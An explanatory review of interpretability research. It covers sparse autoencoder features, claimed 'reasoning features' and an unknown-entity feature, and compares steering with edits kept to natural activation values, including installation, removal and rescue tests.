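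### No dictionary size is final

Training a larger SAE may not reveal the model's real units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines *canonical* units as a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. Its experiments suggest that small SAEs are incomplete and that the features of large ones can be divided.

Researchers tested the completeness of a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) of GPT-2 by adding features from a larger one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller SAE had been missing something, and if it got worse, the new feature duplicated what was already there. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". The larger SAEs in the comparison, with up to 12,288 features, also kept adding new information.

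To test whether features can be divided, researchers trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein became a combination of science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E part is what we would expect if the Einstein feature had absorbed a first-letter feature. Given the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

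Sparsity can explain these combinations too. An SAE can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of them active at a time. With nine features, it can give each combination its own feature, such as "blue square", which is sparser because only one is active at a time. The meta-SAE's parts may not be the model's units either, because researchers also trained it to be sparse. It also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

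### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is to train several dictionaries inside one another, which they call a *Matryoshka SAE* after the Russian dolls. Let $\hat h_m$ be the reconstruction from only the first $m$ features. Instead of one reconstruction error, training minimises the sum

$$\sum_m \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert^2$$

over several sizes, in their main experiment 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature comes later. If the first feature were inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary would have no way to represent the S, and its error would rise. This removes the advantage of absorption, but only if the two features are in different parts of the dictionary.

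In the first-letter test, with 40 active features per token, the method reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and the number of features needed per letter from three to one. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

But *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE's dictionary is too small, its features mix correlated concepts together. Suppose one feature has to cover all S-words, and a fifth of them are "short". The direction with the smallest average error is then $s + 0.2w$, where $s$ is the direction for starting with S and $w$ is the direction for "short". The feature therefore adds some of the "short" direction even on other S-words. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small, so they reduce absorption but increase mixing. Giving them less weight in training improved results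 on several tests, but did not eliminate either problem.

Newer proposals change the training in other ways. *C2R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to sparsity rules that consider one input at a time. It adds a term for consistency across inputs and reports much less of both problems without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains the SAE to learn which features are special cases of others. Much of the evidence for such remedies comes from the first-letter task, so it is less clear how well they work for other concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does extend the test to families of related concepts.

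*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and started a new one from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and more of its features were stable.

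### Separate features, shared effects

Steering a feature that tracks a single concept can still change several concepts. To test this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, wrote a grammar that generates sentences with a known voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). From 382,884 such sentences, they could build training sets that controlled how often concepts occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

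Most features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a classifier helped substantially until it had at least ten. Most methods, including probes trained on labelled examples, became worse at identifying two concepts when their correlation in the training data rose above 0.5.

For steering, the researchers chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept, because Arad and colleagues had found that the features that detect a concept are often not the ones that produce it. They set this feature to five times its highest value and used probes on the final layer to measure how the concepts changed. Their selectivity score is

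$$\frac{\text{size of the change in the intended concept}}{\text{total size of the changes in the other concepts}} .$$

With almost uncorrelated training data, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.33, depending on the SAE and the model. A score of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That total covers every value of the other three concepts, so the average side effect was smaller than the intended effect. But even the best feature, which scored 1.21, had side effects that added up to most of its intended effect. The probes could tell the four concepts apart, so they probably didn't cause the overlap.

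Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. They conclude that the features are *disjoint*, meaning they act on separate parts of the representation, but not *independent*, because steering one can change more than its own concept. For example, suppose steering a sentiment feature raises the positive-sentiment score by 3 and the past-tense score by 1, and steering a tense feature raises the past-tense score by 2. If steering both raises the past-tense score by 3, the effects add up, but the sentiment feature still changes tense.

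Additive effects are only weak evidence that the representations are separate, because in a linear system the effects of any two edits add up, even if their directions overlap. The finding about steering doesn't depend on additivity, because the researchers measured the side effects directly. But five times a feature's maximum is far outside its natural range, so weaker edits could have different side effects.

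## Features said to represent reasoning

A label about what the model is *doing* is harder to check than the labels discussed so far, which were mostly about letters, words or topics. Many recent models write a *reasoning trace*, a long series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Several groups have found SAE features that are more active on these traces than on other text, and have called them reasoning features. But traces also have a recognisable style, with phrases like "wait" and "first, I need to", and a feature that responds only to that style would also be more active on them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to refute the label for hundreds of these features and judged that none were genuine reasoning features.

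### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make one of the more detailed positive claims in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on traces from its reasoning model, R1. They hypothesized that words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" mark moments when the model is reasoning internally. They chose ten words from those that are much more common in R1's traces than in reference solutions to the same problems, after dropping any that are also common in books.

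They then scored each SAE feature by comparing its activity near these words (from two tokens before to three after) with its activity elsewhere:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}} .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation, and $H_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is low if the feature responds to only a few of the ten words. The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536 and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

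For the steering test, Galichin and colleagues tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They kept the nine that helped most, plus one that shortened the traces. For six of these ten features, adding twice the feature's maximum activation improved the score on all three benchmarks. The best result was on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, where feature 61104 raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%. Another feature made the traces 14–21% longer, depending on the benchmark. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features are causally linked to reasoning.

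The steering evidence is weaker than it sounds. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the best result amounts to four more correct answers, and three of the six features gained only one. The gains on MATH-500 partly reflect selection, because the researchers chose the features for doing well on it. Steering feature 61104 made the traces slightly shorter on every benchmark, so longer reasoning can't explain its gain. The reported results don't include a comparison with steering along random directions, and even with one, steering would only be evidence that a feature can control the model's output.

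The researchers also checked when the features appear. They trained an SAE on the original Llama model and ordinary text, then continued training it on the reasoning model, on reasoning traces, or on both. None of the 46 features had a close match in the first SAE, and only 4% had one after training on traces alone. After training on both, 51–60% did, depending on which was introduced first. This suggests the features depend on the reasoning model as well as on the style of the text. But a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold could miss a feature whose direction had rotated during training.

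### Three criteria and a list of candidates

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- Specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. (This covers both specificity and sensitivity as defined earlier.)
- No response to mere cues: it is inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
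- Stability under paraphrase: its activity stays about the same when the wording changes but the reasoning does not.

They found candidates by *contrastive selection*, which means ranking features by how much their activity differs between two bodies of text. For each text, they took the feature's highest activation on any token. They then computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

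$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}} .$$

The reasoning texts were traces for hard mathematics problems or for general questions, and the other texts came from the Pile. The researchers used 1,000 texts of each kind, cut to 64 tokens, and kept the 100 features with the highest $d$. They did this in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning corpus or ranking method. (In one configuration, the results cover only 78 features.)

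In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which counts as a medium to large effect. But they were still weak detectors. In a configuration with an average $d$ of 0.83, a candidate activated more strongly on a random trace than on a random Pile passage about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The candidates also depended on the corpus. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the lists from mathematics and from general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features.

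### Putting cue words into other text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate was most active, then inserted a few of them into Pile passages. In the simplest version, they put three of these tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it, or used them to replace random words. In other versions, they inserted two phrases of two tokens each, one phrase of three tokens, or tokens with the context that usually precedes them. They computed $d$ again, between passages with and without the insertion, and classified each feature by the version that had the largest effect.

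| Effect of the insertion | Class | Share of candidates, main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| $d \geq 0.8$ | Token-driven | 44% |
| $0.5 \leq d < 0.8$ | Partially token-driven | 12% |
| $0.2 \leq d < 0.5$ | Weakly token-driven | 18% |
| Smaller, or not statistically significant | Context-dependent | 26% |

Inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates across the study's 14 main configurations. This headline range counts all three token-driven classes, the weakest of which requires only a small shift in the average. Counting only large effects, the range is 23% to 66%. The headline range also excludes four configurations with the older Gemma 2 models, where at most 8% of candidates showed a large effect, so the cue explanation is much weaker there.

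The researchers measured absolute activations for one configuration in Gemma 3 12B. Inserting a few tokens raised the candidate features' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning traces. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on the traces. A few tokens can therefore reproduce the average level of activation without reproducing the whole pattern.

### A search for counterexamples

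A feature that ignores isolated tokens might still respond to style, so Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of the context-dependent features in each configuration with a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini saw the feature's top tokens and some traces that activated it, and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- Texts without reasoning that fit the hypothesis. These counted as false positives if the feature's activation was more than half its maximum on the original traces.
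- Paraphrases of activating traces that kept the reasoning. These counted as false negatives if the activation was below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, stopping after three successes of each kind or ten rounds. It then gave a verdict based on all the evidence. It judged none of the 248 features in the main configurations to be genuine, and reported high confidence that 236 of them were responding to something else. It also judged none of the 126 features in the other eight configurations to be genuine.

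One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on the "I" of "First, I need to". It responded as strongly to a text about wiping a table as to one about dividing nine cookies among three friends, but it was inactive on a version of the cookie problem without the phrase. Another feature responded to words like "separately" and "individually", including in a text about packing china.

### Why sparsity could favour cues

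Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. They assume that the activations on a trace combine a stable cue, which always points in the same direction, with the content of the reasoning, which varies from trace to trace and is spread evenly over many directions. They also assume that the SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each direction.

The sparsity penalty then shrinks every feature's value by the same amount, and any value smaller than that amount becomes zero. The cue loses little because it is all in one feature, while the content is divided into many small values, most of which become zero. For example, suppose the cue and the content each have length 1, the content covers 900 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.1. The cue keeps a value of 0.9. A typical content value is about 0.03 before the subtraction, and the theorem implies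 that less than 0.3% of the content's squared length remains on average. The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest values.

This effect differs from absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own beyond the cue, which is part of what is in dispute. If backtracking, for instance, had such a direction, then by the same argument an SAE should keep it. Ma and colleagues describe the model as simplified and useful as motivation.

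### Steering three of the candidates

In a supplementary test, the researchers steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidate features from one layer, at twice their maximum activation. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Feature turned up | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
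| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |

The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, but two of the features lowered GPQA accuracy sharply, to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The edits probably damaged the model's output in general, so the results don't show that the features have nothing to do with reasoning. Three features tested at a single strength are also too few to contradict Galichin and colleagues, who used a different model and chose features differently.

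Neither study compared its steering results with those for random features. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) describes a design that compares steering a feature for conversational surprise with steering 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones. The model solves arithmetic puzzles while each feature is steered at twice its own maximum activation.

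### Are the criteria too strict?

Even a good feature might fail a search of this kind. If a feature were wrong on one text in ten, 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample would produce about five, and the search required only three. Ma and colleagues also did not run a positive control, such as a search on a feature for Arabic script whose label was known to be right. But the search usually succeeded quickly. In three quarters of the 153 cases for which the paper gives the number of rounds, it took at most two, so at least three in ten of Gemini's texts of each kind worked in those cases. These features fail often on text written to expose them, though the search doesn't show how often they fail on ordinary text.

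Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning describes someone working out which car tyre is low. Some paraphrases keep a calculation but omit the passage where the writer decides what to calculate, so a feature for planning should be inactive on them. The 64-token excerpts also leave little room for a model to reach a conclusion, notice a mistake and go back.

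Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, provide some evidence that features can come closer to meeting the criteria. They suspected that SAEs learn surface details because they reconstruct one token at a time, so they trained one on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They then looked for a feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, fixed its threshold, and tested it on rewritten passages. Some rewrites kept the reasoning but removed cue words, and others kept the cue words but removed the reasoning. The backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, compared with under 5% for features from two token-level SAEs.

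It still missed a third of those passages, so a strict search would probably refute it too. Wang and colleagues also report the average of two rates, how often a feature is active on reasoning without cues and how often it is inactive on cues without reasoning. This average was 59–64% for variants of a related SAE that also predicts a neighbouring passage, compared with 47% and 26% for the token-level SAEs. A feature that was never active would score 50%, so the improvement is real but modest.

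### When a cue feature does more

A feature that responds to the word "wait" can also affect the reasoning that follows. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) reports that features active just before the word both predict it and influence how the model reasons afterward.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction that separates these roles more clearly. Using the same DeepSeek model as Galichin and colleagues, they averaged its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before it backtracked and subtracted the average over comparable positions in all traces. Adding the resulting direction made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. Adding random noise did too, but much less. A version of the direction computed from the original Llama model's activations worked about as well, even though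 it did not directly raise the logits of "wait" or "but". It had no such effect on the original model, so the reasoning model seems to use an existing direction in a new way.

This direction is a poor detector of backtracking. It is active throughout the traces, sometimes when the model isn't backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. It would fail the specificity criterion even though it influences the behaviour. Ma and colleagues' criteria concern which texts activate a feature, so they can refute a label such as "active when the text contains reasoning" but can't establish what the feature contributes while a model solves a problem.

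The criteria have also not been applied to the 46 features that started the argument. Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE but chose their own candidates from it by Cohen's $d$. Since the ReasonScore is higher for features that are active near any of ten cue words, many of the 46 might well respond to inserted tokens, but this is untested.

### Reasoning spread over many features

Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out features that mix cues with reasoning, or reasoning information that is spread over many features or represented nonlinearly. Suppose the information is spread over three features, which respond to setting out a plan, calculating and checking the answer. A paraphrase might turn off the first and turn on the third. Each feature would then fail the stability criterion, even if some combination of the three tracked reasoning well.

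Testing whether features represent reasoning requires editing or reading groups of them. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used a form of interchange on small Pythia models. They copied the values of a small set of features from a run whose prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning into a run without that request. This raised the log-probability of the correct answer to mathematics problems.

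Groups of features can also rely on cues. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) selected features of Llama 3.1 8B that together separated good reasoning from bad. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases, without access to the model's activations, separated them about as well. The features were largely detecting whether the solution was finished, since most of the separation came from the text's length, whether a formatted block had been closed, and whether the final answer was in a box.

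## A feature for unknown names: steering compared with natural use

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes two features of Gemma 2, one active mostly on names the model knows facts about and the other mostly on names it doesn't know. It is fairly clear which texts activate these features, but whether the model uses them is an open question. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the model decline almost every question about unfamiliar names. In October 2026, Che and Li reproduced a strong steering effect, but when they gave the features values that they take on ordinary inputs, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

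### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted an entity as known if Gemma got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the rest.

For each SAE feature, the researchers computed how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names, and took the difference as its score. To find features that work for every kind of entity, they ranked features by their worst score across the four entity types. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens.

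The best feature for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", on a film called "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The best feature for known names is active on the real names. On 283 songs released after the model's training data ends, features for unknown names were active more often and features for known names less often, as expected.

Several experiments suggested that the features affect behaviour:

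- On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-name feature made the 2B chat model decline nearly all of them. The researchers ran the same edit with ten random features for comparison.
- Asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the chat model declined to answer. With the known-name feature turned up, it invented an answer.
- The researchers altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name feature's direction. The model then declined far less often.
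- Some attention heads move facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. Steering with the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma, which Google had not yet taught to decline questions, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the later training reused an existing mechanism.

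The strongest interpretation of this evidence is that the unknown-name feature represents whether a name is familiar to the model, and that the chat model answers or declines based on it. If so, changing the feature's value on a familiar name to its value on an unfamiliar one should make the model decline more often.

### Steering inside and outside the natural range

Che and Li first checked the original evidence on the 2B chat model. On 800 entities that were not used to select the features, the unknown-name feature scored 0.745. This is the probability that a random unknown entity activates it more than a random known one, so guessing would score 0.5. The known-name feature scored 0.874 on the equivalent test.

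On 400 questions about unknown entities, Che and Li found that steering raised the rate of *abstention*, meaning replies that decline to answer or claim not to know, from 33.0% to 79.0%. Ferrando and colleagues' original figure of nearly 100% was higher partly because they scored replies by searching for stock phrases. That method would have put Che and Li's steered rate at 92.3%. Che and Li used a language model as judge, which did not count a reply as an abstention if it gave an answer, however hedged.

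The published steering adds 400 times the feature's decoder direction $d$ to the activations. An SAE computes a feature's value using a separate encoder direction $w$, and for this feature $w^\top d$ is about 0.28. Steering therefore raises the feature's value by about $400 \times 0.28 \approx 113$, from a typical 4.8 to 117.8. The feature's highest value on 400 unedited questions was 31.7.

Che and Li then took 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the feature to a chosen value at the last token of each entity's name.

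| Value of the unknown-name feature | Abstentions out of 400 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 148 | 37.0% |
| 15.5, about the 95th percentile of natural values | 154 | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that published steering reaches | 196 | 49.0% |

Setting the feature to a value within its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), and setting it to an extreme value raised abstention by 12 points. The published steering, which also edits every token after the name up to the end of the prompt, raised it by 46 points. Much of that effect probably comes from editing those later tokens.

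A test at natural values might be too weak to detect anything. To check, Che and Li fitted a direction for refusing instructions and set it to the average value it has on prompts that the model refuses. This raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts, so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect at a single token.

### One entity under two names

The known-name feature failed a different test. "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" are about the same video game, but the model is more likely to recognise the full title. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the known-name feature's activation.

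If that feature were responsible for the benefit, copying its value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt should have improved the answers. Accuracy instead fell by 0.2 points, or one correct answer out of 500. Copying the whole residual-stream vector at the same token and layer raised accuracy by 10.6 points. That vector therefore contained the useful information, but copying this feature's value did not transfer it.

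### Installation, removal and rescue

To measure sufficiency and use, Che and Li compare pairs of inputs. In the entity experiments, the comparison input $c_0$ asks about a known entity, and the target input $c_1$ asks the same type of question about an unknown one. Let $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ be the feature's natural values on the two inputs, and let $Y(c, z)$ be the model's behaviour on input $c$ when the feature has value $z$. The *natural contrast* is the average difference in behaviour without any edit:

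$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big].$$

*Installation* gives the comparison input the target's value. The share of the natural contrast that this reproduces measures sufficiency:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]}{\Delta}.$$

*Removal* gives the target input the comparison's value. The share of the contrast that disappears is evidence of use:

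$$\rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)\big]}{\Delta}.$$

*Downstream rescue* is a second test of use. The researchers edit an earlier part of the model in a way that changes both the feature and the behaviour, then restore only the feature, leaving the earlier edit in place. If $Y_U$ is the behaviour under the earlier edit and $Y_{U+R}$ is the behaviour once the feature is restored, the share of the damage repaired is

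$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{U+R} - Y_U\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U\big]}.$$

The experiment on Llama 3.1 8B uses a direction computed as the average activation on unknown names minus the average on known names, rather than an SAE feature. Che and Li call this direction *dense* because it doesn't come from a sparse dictionary. They fitted it on entities that were not in the 400 pairs they used for testing.

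| Run | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Known names, unedited | 120 |
| Known names, with values from unknown names | 280 |
| Unknown names, unedited | 299 |
| Unknown names, with values from known names | 287 |
| Unknown names, after an edit at layer 12 | 249 |
| The same, with the direction restored at layer 15 | 262 |

The natural contrast is $299 - 120 = 179$ questions. Installation adds $280 - 120 = 160$, which is $160/179 = 0.89$ of the contrast. Removal takes away $299 - 287 = 12$, which is $12/179 = 0.07$ of it. The layer 12 edit reduces abstentions by 50 and restoring the direction brings back 13, so rescue is $13/50 = 0.26$.

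Installing a feature and removing it can have effects this different when a model has more than one route to the same behaviour. For example, if either of two switches can turn on a lamp, turning one on when both are off lights the lamp, but turning one off when both are on changes nothing. If the lamp needs both switches, turning one on when both are off does nothing, but turning one off when both are on turns the lamp off.

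Rescue can reveal use that removal misses. If either of two switches can light the lamp and an earlier fault turns both off, restoring one is enough to light it. Che and Li therefore measure the strength of use by the larger of the removal and rescue effects. In Llama, the rescue effect is larger than the removal effect but still low, so this kind of simple redundancy doesn't fully explain the result.

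### How much of the behaviour each representation carries

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

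The Gemma experiments used 148 pairs, with a natural contrast of 41 questions. Installing the unknown-name feature's value made the model decline 13 questions that it had answered and answer 8 that it had declined. The net change of 5 questions is a 0.12 share of the natural contrast. The 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature might account for none of the contrast or as much as a third. This is enough to reject the strongest reading, that the feature accounts for most of the contrast, but not to show that the feature has no role.

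The small natural difference helps explain why steering looked so much stronger. The feature's value was on average only 4.6 higher on the unknown names than on the matched known ones, and the published steering raises it by about 25 times that amount.

The dense direction in Gemma had a larger effect than either SAE feature, with the same pairs and a similar location. Information about familiarity is evidently present there and affects behaviour, but the published features capture only part of it. The two dense directions also show why a label doesn't transfer between models. Researchers computed both in the same way, and both fit the label "unknown name", but the Llama direction has high sufficiency and low use, while the Gemma direction has low sufficiency and high use.

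A direction can also detect unknown names but have little effect when used for steering. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a linear direction separated invented entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onward, but barely steered the model. Pushing along it made fabrication worse. A refusal direction did steer the model, but detected invented entities poorly. This gap between detection and steering appeared in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, rotating the detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60%.

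The last row of the table shows a successful case. The task is subject–verb agreement, in which the model should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) identifies features in Pythia 70M that detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Che and Li tested 147 of these features, spread over six layers, as one set, using 232 pairs of prompts. They wrote the prompts with new nouns because the published test examples reused the nouns that the labels were based on.

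The measure of behaviour is the singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's. It averages −3.21 after plural subjects and 4.10 after singular ones. Setting the features to their singular values after plural subjects raised it to 3.71, almost the natural singular level. In a variant that used average values, random feature sets of the same size and similar activity changed the measure by at most 0.65.

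This case is much easier than abstention because it involves 147 features instead of one, a choice between two verb forms instead of a free reply, and a very small model. The comparison therefore shows that the tests can give values near 1, but not why the entity features score so low. A larger set of familiarity features might score higher.

### Writing the same value in two ways

"Set the feature to 15" doesn't specify a single edit, because many changes to the residual stream give the same encoder reading. Che and Li compared two methods for the agreement features. The *decoder update* adds each feature's decoder direction in proportion to the requested change:

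$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_f (z_f^* - z_f)\, d_f .$$

Here $z_f$ is the current value and $z_f^*$ is the requested one. Running the encoder on the edited vector usually doesn't return exactly $z_f^*$, because the features overlap. The *encoder-constrained update* instead searches for a change to $h$ that makes the encoder return the requested values to within 0.001.

| Update | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
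|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Encoder-constrained | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The encoder-constrained update matched the requested values far more closely, but reproduced less of the behaviour in two of the three tests. This can happen because later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output. Suppose later layers read along the unit vector $d$ and the encoder reads along the unit vector $w$, with $w^\top d = 0.5$. Adding $w$ raises the encoder's reading by 1 but the later layers' reading by only 0.5, while adding $d$ does the reverse.

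Checking only which verb the model preferred would have hidden the difference between the updates, because the model preferred the intended verb in about 99% of pairs with either one. The average error in the logit difference was 0.6 with the decoder update and 1.5 with the encoder-constrained update.

For the single entity features, Che and Li also edit along the decoder direction, but they scale the edit so that the encoder gives the requested value. For the unknown-name feature, this makes the edit about 3.5 times as large as the plain decoder update. The feature's weak effect is therefore not due to the edit falling short of the requested value.

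### Natural-sized edits to other behaviours

The gap between steering and natural values also appears in tasks that don't involve names. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) had a Qwen model change verbs to the past tense and a Llama model translate English words into Spanish. They gave each model ten examples with the answers shuffled, then tried to restore the correct behaviour by adding a *function vector*, which is built from the average output of selected attention heads on prompts with correct examples.

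Steering worked, but the vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as large as the typical natural difference between shuffled and correct prompts. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Copying the complete activation from a correct prompt at that one layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing the last token's activations at that layer and all later ones.

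That last result is a reason to interpret negative findings cautiously. If even the full natural activation has no effect at one layer, a feature may fail there more because of the location than because of the feature. Location can't explain the alias result, where copying the full activation recovered nearly the whole gain. For abstention, Che and Li report swapping the features and the dense direction but not the full activation, so it is harder to tell how much any edit at that token could achieve.

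Shih and colleagues also give a positive example, using a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. In one version, the states and moves correspond to turns and flips of a square, so the order of the moves matters. They then edited the model's internal representation of a written state without changing the text. If the model computes from this representation, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the edited state.

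It did so in 91% of cases for the square and 80% for another set of moves, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which could not happen if the edit merely pushed the model towards one answer. However, the researchers had trained the model to write down its state, so this doesn't show that ordinary models keep such records of familiar names.

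### Limits of the evidence

Che and Li tested three fairly small models, and most of their edits affect one token at one layer. Wider edits can have much larger effects. Removing the refusal direction at one token reduced refusals by 6 points, but removing it at every layer and token reduced them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues changed the weights to block the unknown-name direction throughout the model, and refusals dropped sharply. That result is therefore compatible with the weak effect of removal at one token, and it remains the best evidence that the model uses the direction somewhere. But their comparison with random features was for steering, not for this edit.

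Later layers may also compensate for a missing feature, in which case removal and rescue would underestimate its contribution. Che and Li did not run rescue on the published features, so the removal scores are lower limits on the measured strength of use. The pairs are also imperfect, because a known film and an unknown one differ in more than familiarity.

Keeping one feature within its natural range doesn't guarantee that the whole activation is natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both natural, but copying the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found that three common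 methods, including SAEs, produced activations that departed from natural ones. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore the change, but others can activate pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that there is zero probability that any prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. Even small edits would presumably fail to match exactly, so the theorem doesn't help separate mild edits from extreme ones.

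### Causal abstraction

The idea behind interchange comes from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory for neural networks. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its variables to part of the network, and makes the same swap in both. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the two should give the same output.

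Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one part of it stores the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces that part's value with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. Under the hypothesized algorithm, the output should be $9 + 3 = 12$, which neither run gives without the swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

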